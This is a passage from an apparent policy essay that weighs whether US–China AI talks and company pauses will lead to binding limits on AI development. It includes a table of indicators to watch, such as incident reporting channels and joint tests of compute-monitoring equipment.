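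The diplomatic record is only a few months old. It is about equally consistent with governments intending to adopt limits and with governments wanting to look active, since both would probably begin by talking about incidents. It also includes no monitoring yet, because neither country has let the other inspect anything. The companies' record is more informative. It suggests that they will restrain themselves briefly after an alarming incident, but that promises of restraint weaken when competitors are free to ignore them.

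Future events could separate the two readings more clearly.

| What to watch | If early steps lead to limits | If early steps replace limits |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The governments define an incident, and one of them reports its own before journalists do | A known incident occurs and nobody uses the channel |
| US–China dialogue | Arms-control officials and engineers join, and the two sides test a monitoring device together | Meetings repeat the same general principles |
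| Company pauses | They begin under a published rule, and outsiders confirm when they start and end | They follow bad publicity and end when the company chooses |
| Proposed laws | Supporters cite the talks as a reason to adopt limits | Opponents cite the talks as a reason to wait |
| A monitoring method that passes its tests | Governments accept at least a modest cap | Governments ask for more tests |

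The reaction to a successful test would be the strongest evidence of whether limits would follow, because the usual reason for waiting would be gone. A request for more tests could still be honest, since a method that works on one rack may fail in a large data center. To make excuses easier to spot, governments and companies could publish beforehand what detection rate, on what size of cluster, would be enough for them to accept a particular limit. The employees who signed the statement could ask their companies to do this now.

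Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Another statement about human control would be very little evidence that the two governments are building verification. An agreed definition of an incident would be modest evidence, and a joint test of monitoring equipment would be much stronger evidence. If they also set a date for even a loose limit, that would remove most of the case that the talks are a substitute for limits.
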